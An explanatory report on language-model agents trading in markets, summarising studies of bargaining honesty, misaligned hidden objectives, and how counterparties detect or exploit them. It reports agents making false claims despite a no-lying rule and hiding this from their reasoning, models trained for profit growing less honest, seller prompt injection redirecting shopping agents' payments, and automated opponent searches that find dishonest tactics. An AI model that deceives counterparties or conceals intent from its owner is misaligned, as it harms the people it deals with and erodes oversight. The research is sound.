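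Werewolf is a hidden-role game, not a market, so players have no goods to inspect. The game also never reveals an eliminated player's role, so they get little of the feedback that a buyer gets. Players expect the werewolves to lie, which gives a third liar some cover. Counterparties in a market should do better wherever they can check the goods. But a language model can probably pursue a different objective in a market, too, without talking differently, so a counterparty that has only the messages to go on is likely to miss the hidden objective.

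An owner who can read its agent's private reasoning is in a better position, but that reasoning can become less revealing. When Taraz and colleagues added a rule that agents must never lie on their users' behalf, 28 out of 100 agents still made false claims, compared with 30 without the rule. However, 12 of those 28 acknowledged the falsehood in their reasoning beforehand, compared with 21 of the 30 without the rule.

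### Bargainers that mislead and still get less

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested both how honest agents are about what they would accept and how readily their counterparties believe them. The incentive to mislead came from the bargaining itself, as it did for the vending agents that put false claims in their emails.

A buyer and a seller haggled over cheap groceries such as rice, salt or tinned tuna. Each privately knew their own limit, which was the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. The buyer's limit was always higher than the seller's, so a deal could always benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices, and if they never made a deal, both got nothing.

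The researchers let both agents, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither know the other side's limit. An uninformed agent knew only the range the limit came from. Each of five models played 80 games in each condition against a copy of itself. GPT-5.2, given both limits, then read the transcripts and scored the informed agent's honesty and the uninformed agent's credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means keeping quiet without misleading. A credulity score of 2 means weighing claims critically, and 3 means tending to trust them.

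The table shows the results when only one side knew both limits. The shares are of the total gain available from trade.

| Model | Share won by uninformed buyer | Share won by uninformed seller | Honesty of informed seller / buyer | Credulity of uninformed buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 |
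| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 |

Informed agents usually misled without stating a plain falsehood. For example, one Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller called $1.95 a fair price for goods it would have sold for $1.29. Uninformed agents were mildly trusting, but when neither side knew the other's limit, most agents were somewhat sceptical.

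The informed side got the smaller share with every model. If the seller of a bag of rice would accept $1.50 and the buyer would pay $2.50, an even split is a price of $2.00. Sonnet 4.6's average results correspond to a price of about $1.79 when only the seller knew both limits and about $2.18 when only the buyer did. Standard bargaining theory predicts the reverse, since the informed side can make an offer just good enough for the other to accept, or hold out strategically. The comparison is a little loose because those predictions come from games with different rules, such as one side making a final offer. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary runs where the two sides took turns. The effect also varies in size. Qwen's buyer got a 58% share when uninformed and 56% when both sides were fully informed, a difference of only two percentage points.

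Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents gave too much weight to the uninformed agents' opening prices. The lies did not move the price much, but an extreme opening bid did, and it contained no claim that anyone could doubt.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found much the same in a richer setting, where Qwen3-235B agents bargained over a car with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. No agent had a misaligned objective. The researchers assigned each side random preferences and told neither, one or both sides what the other cared about. They also read the agents' private reasoning to see what each believed about its partner. Agents inferred some preferences from the conversation alone at a rate above chance, and agents that had been told their partner's preferences were much more accurate.

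Knowing what the buyer wanted made the seller worse off. On a scale from 0 (the point of walking away) to 1 (the ideal deal), the seller's average fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The informed seller moved its offers towards the buyer's wishes without getting much in return. In deals for a sedan, the first price anyone mentioned predicted the final price far better than did how much either side cared about price. Deals were no more efficient when agents had to write down what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer.

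Working out what a misaligned trader wants and profiting from it are separate abilities, so a counterparty may do the first and still fail at the second. This is somewhat reassuring for the trader's owner, but it depends on current models being poor bargainers, which training can change.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its own bargaining profit as the reward. When they trained only the buyer, the average price moved in its favour by about 45% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. When they trained only the seller, the price moved in its favour by 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm, and its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. In the second case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

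When one model was trained for profit by playing both roles against itself, prices shifted towards the seller rather than settling on an even split. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal, which destroyed up to 14% of the total gain from trade in the conditions where one side knew more. Where neither side knew the other's limit, sellers became less honest, but buyers became slightly more trusting, by about 0.15 points. The trained model's messages were nearly identical to the original's bland pleasantries, and only its prices were more aggressive. This evidence comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the agents never met the same partner twice.

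### Shopping agents and dishonest sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) examined buying agents that can choose among sellers. In its simulated market, assistants shopped on behalf of customers, and other agents represented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The researchers wrote the dishonesty into the business descriptions. Some businesses claimed fake awards, invented thousands of satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Others used prompt injection, text disguised as a system instruction that orders the assistant to choose them.

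Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, though the strongest injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable, and injections often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and invented popularity also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-14B paid manipulators very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

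All the models, including those that resisted lies, strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions, so a dishonest seller might gain more by replying quickly than by lying to it. An assistant that never looks at a second offer also gives up the easiest way to judge the first. The market was static, so buyers had no chance to learn from earlier purchases.

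Newer tests suggest that stronger models do not solve the problem when sellers' descriptions are the only evidence. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used real software tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram. They first ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which questions each could answer. Seller agents for ten competing tools then rewrote the tools' descriptions over 19 rounds. The sellers were told only to get selected more often, so any dishonesty was induced by that instruction. The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions.

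Sellers running on each of the five models tested came to exaggerate what their tools delivered. With four of the models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. In some markets, more detailed descriptions helped buyers. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash went much further. They claimed data that was missing from their own sample output and copied the wording of the best-selling tools until the descriptions looked alike.

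The sellers' descriptions pooled, meaning that good and bad tools sounded alike and buyers could not reliably tell them apart. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%. With little else to go on, buyers chose the first tool on the list 61% to 79% of the time, although the order was random. The best Amazon tool's share of the choices fell from about 63% to 11%, so the pooling hurt honest sellers too. Adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned kept the exaggeration mild, but buyers don't control sellers' instructions.

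The experiment was deliberately difficult for the buyers. Each question started a new session, so buyers could not remember having picked a useless tool, and they had no ratings or usage figures. Tang and colleagues did not test fake awards or prompt injection, so their results don't show whether newer models resist those better than Sonnet 4.5 did.

Traders in *BazaarBench* had memories and ratings but still completed most of the bad deals. In the adversarial runs, 20 of the 100 traders were given instructions to take money from the others, for example by listing goods they did not own. The share of their sales that went through despite missing goods or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. Both sides still confirmed 83% of all agreed deals involving these traders, down only slightly from 86%.

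The averages hide large differences between models. With GPT-5.4 as the planted trader, the share of bad sales rose from 14% to 55%. The share barely changed with GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4-mini, so buyers had little new misconduct to notice in those cases. Buyers also had poor tools for noticing misconduct. Shipped goods came with no inspection, and an in-person inspection returned the quality value stored with the listing without checking the seller's actual stock.

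The researchers went back over the completed deals to estimate what a real check would have caught, assuming that any buyer who had inspected before confirming would have found the problem and refused. In that case, buyers would have rejected 356 of the adversarial traders' sales, and only 14 bad ones would have gone through. The planted instructions had raised average weekly earnings per trader from $20 to $33. With working inspections, they would have raised them from $17.65 to $18.18.

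## Exploiting a trader whose true objective is known or guessed

Buyers in *BazaarBench* lost money because they had no good way to check what they were buying. A buyer who has worked out what her partner really wants is in a much better position. Her gain depends on how sure she is and how much a wrong guess would cost her.

### What a liking for deals costs the owner

Suppose a desk costs the furniture maker $10 and is worth $20 to the buyer. An ordinary agent sells at any price above $10. The deal-loving agent behaves as though any sale were worth an extra $4, so it accepts prices down to $6.

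If both sides know each other's limits and bargain equally well, they may split the gain evenly. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues use it to describe a trade between fully informed agents. The buyer and an ordinary agent would settle at $15, halfway between $10 and $20, while the deal-loving agent would settle at $13, halfway between $6 and $20. A buyer who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer does better, because she can offer the lowest price the agent will accept.

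| How the price is set | Seller's agent | Price | Owner's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | Ordinary | $15 | $5 | $5 |
| Even split | Deal-loving | $13 | $3 | $7 |
| Buyer's single offer | Ordinary | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Buyer's single offer | Deal-loving | $6 | −$4 | $14 |

The furniture maker could order its agent never to sell below cost. That would stop the sales at $6, but the even split would stay at $13 because that is above the limit. A higher limit would protect more of the profit but lose customers who value the desk below it.

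### When a low offer is worth the risk

A buyer is seldom sure of the type. Suppose she can make only one offer and thinks there is a probability q that the agent is deal-loving. Both types accept $10, which gains her $10 for certain. Only the deal-loving type accepts $6, which gains her $14 with probability q. The low offer is better if

14q > 10, or q > 5/7

which is about 71%. At a suspicion of 20%, the low offer would earn her $2.80 on average, so she offers $10 just as she would if she suspected nothing.

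If she can make a second offer without risk, she should start at $6 whatever her suspicion, since she can still offer $10 after a refusal. Her average gain is then 10 + 4q. But a refusal may end the talks, or another buyer may take the desk before she offers again. If the chance of losing the desk after a refusal is b, starting at $6 has a higher average gain than starting at $10 when b is less than 0.4q / (1 − q). At a suspicion of 20%, that limit is 10%.

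This assumes that the agent treats every offer as the last one. A deal-loving agent that expects a $10 offer to follow will reject $6 and hold out for a first offer of at least 10 − 4b, which is $9.60 if b, the chance of losing the deal, is 10%. The lower first offer now saves the buyer only 4b if the agent is deal-loving and costs her an average of 10b if it is ordinary. She should therefore try it only if q is above 5/7, the same threshold as in the single-offer case, whatever b is.

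A buyer therefore risks little by probing an agent that gives in whenever she threatens to leave, as the furniture maker's agent does. Repeated dealings also help her. If she thinks her suspicion about the agent has a 20% chance of being right, one take-it-or-leave-it offer of $6 leaves her $7.20 worse off on average than an offer of $10. But if the agent accepts, she can save $4 on each later desk, so the test pays for itself if she expects to buy more than nine of them. When many sellers use the same model, she can also try what she learned from one seller on the others.

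### Betting against mistaken traders

A buyer who wants a desk for her office can pay $6 and ignore later prices, but a dealer who buys desks to resell has to consider that the same agent may offer the next desk to his customers for $6. The dealer's problem is clearest in share markets, since most people who buy shares intend to sell them later.

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models investors who misjudge a share's future price and whose mood changes unpredictably. These "noise traders" want profit like everybody else, but to someone on the other side of the trade, their errors look much like a hidden taste for or against the share. When noise traders push the price too low, informed investors hold back from buying enough to correct it, because the noise traders may become even more pessimistic before the informed investors have to sell.

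Suppose a share is worth $100 and noise traders have pushed its price down to $90. An investor buys it with a loan that she has to repay in a month. There is a 60% chance that the price will have recovered by then and a 40% chance that it will have fallen to $78. She would make $10 if she could wait long enough, but over the month her expected gain is $1.20, with a 40% chance of losing $12.

In the model of De Long and colleagues, a safe asset and a risky one pay identical dividends. If everyone were informed, both would cost 1. With noise traders in the market, the price of the risky one is

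p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ\*) / (1 + r) + μρ\* / r − 2γμ²σ² / (r(1 + r)²)

Here μ is the share of noise traders, and ρ is how much they currently overestimate the next price. This error has mean ρ\* and variance σ². The dividend, which equals the interest rate, is r, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. The terms after the 1 reflect how far the current error is from its mean, the mean error itself, and a discount for the risk that the error will change. The discount remains even when noise traders are right on average, although the asset pays the same as the safe one.

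An informed investor in this model stakes an amount equal to the expected profit per unit divided by 2γ times the variance of the next price. If the noise traders' unpredictability doubles that variance, the investor halves the stake. A trader with an erratic misalignment is therefore harder to exploit than one with a steady bias, at least for anyone who has to resell. De Long and colleagues also found that noise traders can earn more on average than the people betting against them, which affects how long they stay in the market.

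### When a rival has to sell

The investor with the loan may run out of time before the noise traders change their minds, but sometimes the trader on the other side has less time. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) studies a large trader who is forced to sell, for example by its lenders, while other traders know about it. In the model, the other traders also sell, even though the seller's shares are going cheap, and buy the shares back later.

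A simplified example shows why. A fund must sell ten shares in a thin market, where each share sold lowers the price by $1 and each share bought raises it by $1. The price starts at $100. If nobody interferes, the fund gets about $95 a share on average and the price ends at $90. If a rival sells five shares first, it gets an average of $97.50. The fund's sales then take the price from $95 down to $85, for an average of $90. The rival buys five shares back for an average of $87.50, and the price recovers to $90. The rival has made $50, and the fund has received $50 less than it would have without the rival.

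Brunnermeier and Pedersen also found that traders can profit from causing the crisis. If the fund's lender forces it to sell whenever the price falls to $95, the rival's first five sales are enough to trigger a forced sale. The fund may be loyal to its investors and honest about wanting profit, but it needs to hide that it cannot wait. An AI agent whose owner has set a deadline is in the same position.

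### Agents that know each other's values

Both theories assume that the exploiter knows how to use its knowledge. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents do in *Who Should Know What?*. They told every agent to maximise its own gain, planted no hidden objective, and varied how much each agent knew about the others' values. In the fullest version, every agent knew the others' exact values, so their objectives were known. In a coarser version, agents learned only rankings, or only whether a profitable deal was possible. Each of ten models played against copies of itself.

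The researchers distinguish two uses of information about a trader's objective: finding trades that benefit both sides, and capturing more of the benefit for oneself. The second use can prevent trades that would have benefited both sides. For example, a buyer who values a desk at $20 and knows that it cost the seller $10 may bid $11, while a seller who knows what the buyer would pay may ask for $19. If each side can name a price only once, they fail to trade, although any price between the bid and the ask would suit both.

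This is roughly what happened in the study's auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. With full disclosure instead of rankings, the agents demanded better prices, and bids more often fell short of asks. The share of possible gains that the agents realised fell from 94.6% with rankings to 64.1% with full disclosure for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7, and from 97% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

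In a second setting, two agents swapped goods over up to eight messages. Erdogan and colleagues counted "extractive" counteroffers, which raise the proposer's gain while lowering both the partner's gain and the total gain. Several models made more of these when they knew their partner's exact values. With this information, total gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol, but rose from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 68.9% to 79.0% for GPT-6 Luna. Some models therefore needed the detail to find good trades.

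The third setting was haggling over a single good. Its score is

4 × (value − price) × (price − cost) / (value − cost)²

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if there is no deal. A desk sold at $13 would score 0.84, and one sold at $10 would score 0. With six messages, full disclosure cut Grok 4.7's average score from 0.71 to 0.17 and raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83.

Cosentino and colleagues found that agents that knew a partner's preferences did not reliably get better deals. The newer study shows that some models now use such knowledge to make tougher demands. But both sides in that study knew each other's values, so it does not show whether an agent would profit from knowing its partner's values when the partner doesn't know the agent's.

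### Finding a weakness by trial

An opponent can exploit an agent without knowing or guessing the agent's objective, by trying many approaches and keeping the profitable ones. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Profit is the Red Team*. Their search program repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an opponent running on GPT-5.2, played each version against a fixed target agent, and kept the best versions, judging them only by the opponent's profit.

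In one of the four games, two agents divided 100 between them. Each had a cost of 30, which left 40 to gain, and each got nothing if they failed to agree. Before the search, the opponent earned between 20 and 22 against each of six target models, about half of the available gain. After the search, it earned between 39 (against GPT-5.2) and 65 (against GPT-OSS-120B). A target loses money if it agrees to give the opponent more than 40, and would do better to make no deal, yet all six targets lost money on average. GPT-5.2's averages imply that it made no deal in about a third of its games and lost about 20 per game in the rest.

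The winning opponents mostly used dishonest negotiating tactics, such as false urgency, invented constraints and untrue claims about the rules. Wang and colleagues had not suggested any of these. They had also not given the targets a hidden objective, so a loss need not reflect a preference for closing deals. A target that believes a false rule is making an honest error, while one that accepts a loss to avoid ending without a deal is closer to the furniture maker's agent. The search can find either weakness without determining which one it is.

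The researchers then collected each target's worst games, had the target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put those rules at the top of its instructions. Against the same opponent, the six targets now gained between 1.55 and 9.30 on average. Average gains also became positive in two of the other games, a sale and a jointly funded project. In the fourth, an auction, the opponent no longer won at extremely low prices.

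The rules stopped the losses but did not restore an even split, which would have given each target 20. In much the same way, a ban on selling below cost keeps the furniture maker from losing money but does not secure an even split. The main test also used the same opponent that had produced the bad games. Preliminary runs with a newly trained opponent went well in most settings, but some targets needed further rounds of attack and repair.

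People can run this kind of search by hand. In Project Vend, a modified Claude model ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It lost money over time, and Anthropic reports that mischievous employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes a similar case in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where journalists persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away its entire stock, including a games console and a live fish. Either eagerness to please customers or incompetence would explain both cases. These anecdotes are too few to show which it was, but the customers did not need to know the cause to exploit the agents.

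### Undercutting a rival that keeps its price high

A rival can take the misaligned trader's customers, even though it has no deal to offer the trader. In the price market described earlier, firm 1's known reluctance to sell helped the rival more than it helped firm 1, because firm 1 kept its price high and the rival could charge slightly less.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, observed the same pattern in a more competitive market, where two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one takes every customer. The researchers gave neither agent a hidden objective, so any preference for high prices has to be inferred from the agents' behavior. One agent saw the full price history and set a single price each period. The other saw a summary and chose a spread of possible prices from a fixed list, and the program drew one.

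When both agents could see each other's prices, the first agent charged the highest price allowed throughout the last 100 of 300 periods. The second agent matched that price two thirds of the time and charged one step less otherwise, taking 66% of the profit over those 100 periods. When the second agent could no longer see its rival's price, it inferred from its own sales that high prices still worked. It mostly priced below the first agent and took 71% of the profit, although the first agent now retaliated periodically by cutting its price before returning to the maximum.

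The agent that kept its price high was losing customers, but it may not have been making a mistake. In the first run, the two firms together earned 98% of what a monopolist would have earned, at their customers' expense, and even a third of that was far more than either firm would have earned in a price war.

Each of these results comes from a single run, and which agent exploited the other depended on the set-up. When the first agent met a rival that also named one price but saw only a summary, the rival took 86% of the late profit if it could see prices and 25% if it could not. In a repeat of the visible-price version with GPT-5.6 Terra, the two agents split the profit equally without step-by-step reasoning, but the first agent took 96% with it.

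Bichler and colleagues have firmer evidence on conventional pricing algorithms, from ten runs against each opponent. A language-model agent that updated its prices every 25 periods earned 71% to 72% of all profit over 2,000 periods against each of four such algorithms. These algorithms learn slowly and keep testing high prices for a long time, and the agent profited by pricing just below them. Another kind of language-model agent lost its advantage against faster learners that can work out what every price would have earned. In one run, such a learner earned 71% of the profit. An agent can thus be exploited because it learns slowly, even if its objective is ordinary.

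### Llama among agents that break their word

In all these cases, one side exploits a leaning or weakness in the other. The roles can also be reversed, so that an agent that hides its plans exploits one that takes announcements at face value. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *When Agents Lie*, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. They told every agent to maximise its outcome, so the deceit came from incentives.

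Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others in turn, and then chose its move in secret. Afterwards everyone saw all the moves and payoffs and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Comparing the plan with the announcement shows whether an agent that broke its word had already planned to. In the settings with the most broken announcements, agents had planned more than 90% of them, at least according to their written plans.

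The clearest results come from the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, and a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Each diner nets $3 if all order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one. A diner who alone switches to the expensive dish gains $3.80, because the others pay most of the difference. Each diner is therefore tempted to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one.

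| Group | Announcing order of the minority | Minority's average | Majority's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Llama, 4 GPT | First | $0.82 | $2.37 |
| 1 Llama, 4 GPT | Last | $0.23 | $2.68 |
| 1 Llama, 4 Claude | First | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| 1 Llama, 4 Claude | Last | −$0.10 | $2.67 |
| 2 Llama, 3 GPT | Second and fourth | $4.38 | $1.53 |
| 2 Llama, 3 Claude | Second and fourth | $0.64 | $3.34 |

A lone Llama agent could have earned about $2 a round by always ordering the expensive dish, but it did much worse in both kinds of group. The gap appeared in the first round and did not close over the next nine, although the Llama agent saw every order and payoff. Hearing all the other announcements first increased its losses. When Claude and GPT agents played each other, none gained an advantage. They all ordered the expensive dish and, within a few rounds, stopped pretending that they would order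 anything else.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how models treat announcements. Llama behaves as if announcements were commitments and adjusts its own order to them, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. On this account, Llama is exploited because it trusts the announcements. It has no hidden objective, and the other agents do not need to discover one to exploit it.

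The explanation fits the GPT groups better than the Claude groups. With a lone Llama agent announcing first, GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements and Claude agents only 14%. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time, so they had usually announced it, and that Llama still ordered the cheap dish in about half of all rounds. That looks more like habit than misplaced trust. In groups made up only of Llama agents, each one typically announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned an average of $2.99 there, but the same habit costs an agent money when the others do not share it.

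Llama rated GPT agents only about 1.2 to 1.8 out of 5, which is also evidence against the explanation that it simply trusted them. If a preference for the cheap dish predicts Llama's orders better than its instruction to maximise its payoff does, Llama is closer to the deal-loving seller than to an agent that was fooled. Neither explanation easily accounts for the group with two Llama agents and three GPT agents, where the Llama agents came out well ahead.

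The effect was weak in most of the other games. The average payoffs of the minority and the majority differed by at most 0.62 in a game about volunteering, 0.45 in one about contributing to a common fund and 0.38 in one about joint effort. The gap reached 8.51 in El Farol, a game in which going to a bar pays $10 if fewer than half of the players go and costs $5 otherwise. Llama agents nearly always stayed at home, for a payoff of zero, so a single Claude agent could go and earn $10. This was not exploitation, because the Llama agents earned as much as they did without Claude.

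### Honesty and being cheated

The Diner's Dilemma results suggest that honesty about one's own plans and vulnerability to other agents' plans are separate traits, so an agent trained to deal honestly may not be cheated more often. The Claude agents mostly announced what they were going to do and the GPT agents mostly did not, yet the Claude agents took more from a lone Llama agent. The Llama agent lost even though it broke about half of its announcements.

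The Claude agents lost little by being honest, because the expensive dish was their best order whatever the others believed. An honest agent loses more in bargaining. If a buyer asks the deal-loving agent for its lowest price and it truthfully answers $6, she will offer $6. But the agent can refuse to answer without lying. Erdogan and colleagues similarly distinguish between what an agent must know and what its partner should learn. A buyer's agent may need to know that its user hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000, but a seller who learned the second figure would use it to ask for more.

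However, when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model for bargaining profit, it earned more and became less honest. Training dishonesty out of an agent might therefore cost its owner some profit. But that loss would come from giving up a tactic, and the agent would not necessarily become easier to deceive.

### Whether better instructions protect an agent

An owner whose agent keeps getting poor deals may not find out. In Project Deal, an experiment from December 2025, Claude agents traded employees' belongings for them. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace where AI agents bought and sold* reports that 69 people took part, each with a budget of $100, and that in the market that counted, their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the four parallel markets, some agents ran on the large model Opus 4.5 and others on the smaller Haiku 4.5.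 Opus agents completed more deals and often sold the same item for more. The people with Haiku agents got worse deals and did not seem to notice.

The gap between Opus and Haiku comes from ability, since nobody gave either a hidden objective. But the furniture maker would be just as unlikely to notice its desks selling for $13 instead of $15, because it has no second agent selling the same desks for comparison.

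Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each offered a book, talked briefly with Claude about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like better. The employees also ranked ten books themselves. The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents were therefore pursuing a somewhat wrong version of what their owners wanted, an honest error caused by missing information. This error limited the market more than poor trading did.

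Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did, so an owner who tells a weak agent to bargain harder may gain little. However, the rules that Wang and colleagues added were also instructions, and they turned GPT-OSS-120B's average loss of 25 into a gain of 7. Those rules came from the agent's worst games against one opponent. An owner can collect such games only by attacking the agent first or by waiting for somebody else to do it.

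## Retaliation and whether it deters

A trader that has lost money to a misaligned partner can retaliate. Retaliating usually costs the trader money at first, so it makes sense only if the partner behaves better afterwards, or if the threat keeps the partner from cheating in the first place. Economists have studied such threats mainly in cartels, where firms agree to limit output and each has a reason to sell more than its share. Customers are better off when a cartel's threats fail, but the same reasoning applies to promises that customers would want traders to keep.

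### What counts as retaliation

Suppose the two firms in the output market agree to produce 22.5 units each, half of what a monopolist would produce, and earn $1,012.50 each. Firm 1 then cheats by producing 33.75 units. The table shows firm 2's options if firm 1 keeps producing that much.

| Firm 2's response | Firm 2's output | Firm 2's profit | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 22.5 | $759 | $1,139 |
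| Best response | 28.125 | $791 | $949 |
| Output of ordinary competition | 30 | $788 | $886 |
| Matching the cheat | 33.75 | $759 | $759 |

The best response costs firm 1 $190, but firm 2 would choose it to protect its own profit even if it had no interest in punishing firm 1. Firm 2 gives up profit in a way that hurts firm 1 only when it produces more than 28.125 units. Even then it may not be retaliating, because an agent that copies its rival's last move would also produce 33.75 units, and it would copy a generous move just as readily.

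Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran nearly this experiment with two agents based on Gemini Pro. Their market is a sixth the size of the one above, so the quantities here are theirs multiplied by six. Without exchanging messages, the agents moved from 30 units each to 22.5 each within five rounds. In round 6 the researchers overrode one agent and made it cheat by producing 33.75. The other raised its output to 30. Three quarters of that increase protected its own profit, and the last 1.875 units cost it about $3.50 and the cheat about $63. When the researchers then cut the cheat's output to 15, the other agent immediately went back to 22.5.

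Yao and colleagues explain the extra units as a dislike of unequal outputs. A simpler explanation is that the agent returned to 30, where it had started, because that is the output of ordinary competition. The researchers planted a single act of cheating and no hidden objective. They may also have encouraged the response. The cooperative prompt they print is from a different game in the study, but it tells the agent to punish a rival that exploits it.

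The agent became more selfish toward the end of the ten rounds. It produced 27 units in round 9 while its partner was still producing 22.5, and it played its exact best response in the last round, when its partner could no longer punish it.

### How a threat holds a profit-maximiser

Under a trigger strategy, a player cooperates until some event occurs and then switches to punishment. In its harshest common form, the grim trigger, one act of cheating ends cooperation for good. If firm 1 cheats, it gains about $127 now and loses $112.50 in every later period, because both firms go back to producing 30 units and earning $900.

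Let δ be the weight that firm 1 gives to a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. The weight is lower if the firm is impatient or if the dealings may soon end. Cheating does not pay if

δ ≥ (1,139 − 1,012.5) / (1,139 − 900) = 9/17

or about 53%. The threat is believable because ordinary competition is a Nash equilibrium, so firm 2 needs no special resolve to carry out the punishment.

The threat weakens if firm 2 might not notice the cheating. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the required weight for sellers that detect a cheat with probability ρ. With the numbers above, their formula becomes

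δ ≥ 9 / (9 + 8ρ)

so a firm that would be caught half the time needs a weight of at least 69%.

### Agents that the threat does not reach

Firm 1 now uses the volume-seeking agent, which values each unit sold at $22.50 on top of profit. Cooperating is worth 1,519 per period to the agent. If it cheats, it produces 45 units, which is worth 2,025 to it.

Suppose firm 2 knows this and threatens to return to ordinary competition. Firm 2's best response to the agent's 45 units is 22.5 units, the same amount it produced under the agreement. The agent therefore gets 2,025 from cheating and 2,025 in every period of punishment, so the threat never deters it, however patient it is. If firm 2 mistakes the agent for a profit-maximiser and goes back to 30 units, the agent produces 41.25 and gets about 1,702, which is still more than it gets from cooperating.

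Firm 1's owner has little reason to step in, because the owner earns $1,012.50 if the agent keeps the agreement and the same amount if the agent breaks it and firm 2 gives way. In the second case, firm 2's profit falls by half, to $506, and customers pay $32.50 a unit instead of $55.

To deter this agent, firm 2 has to threaten something the agent wants. If firm 2 produced 45 units in every period after a cheat, the agent's best response would be to sell 33.75 units, which it values at 1,139. The agent would then cooperate if it gave the next period at least 4/7 (57%) as much weight as the current one. But this threat is harder to believe than the ordinary one, because firm 2 would earn $506 a period while punishing and could earn $791 by cutting output to its own best response. A fine could also work, since the agent still cares about profit, but it would have to exceed $506 for each period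 of cheating, whereas $127 is enough to deter a profit-maximiser.

An agent that only wants to beat its rival is harder still to deter. Suppose firm 1's agent cares only about the gap between the two firms' profits, which is zero under the agreement. By producing 45 units, the agent gets $506 ahead of a rival that stays at 22.5. No output that firm 2 could choose would put the agent behind. If firm 2 also produces 45, the price falls to cost and neither firm makes a profit, but the gap only returns to zero.

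A punishment deters an agent only if it hurts what the agent actually wants, so a firm that is wrong about the objective is likely to choose the wrong punishment. Lost profit is the natural threat against an agent that says it pursues profit. If the agent is misaligned, that threat may fail even though the agent understands it and firm 2 carries it out.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Firm 2 could see firm 1's output in all of these cases. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel in which each firm sees only the market price, which falls both when a firm cheats and when demand happens to be low. To deter cheating, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperating.

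Suppose the price falls below the trigger in 10% of periods when both firms cooperate and in 50% when one cheats by producing 33.75, and that both firms value the next period's profit at 95% of the current period's. Punishments must then last at least five periods to make cheating unprofitable. With five-period punishments, the firms spend a third of their time competing because of false alarms, even if neither ever cheats. Their average profit falls from $1,012.50 to $975.

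Green and Porter point out that the firms in their model know a low price reflects weak demand and not cheating, because each can work out that the others would not profit from cheating. They punish low prices anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they stopped. Their response depends only on the price, whereas a buyer who uses Bayes' rule responds to how likely she thinks it is that the seller is guilty.

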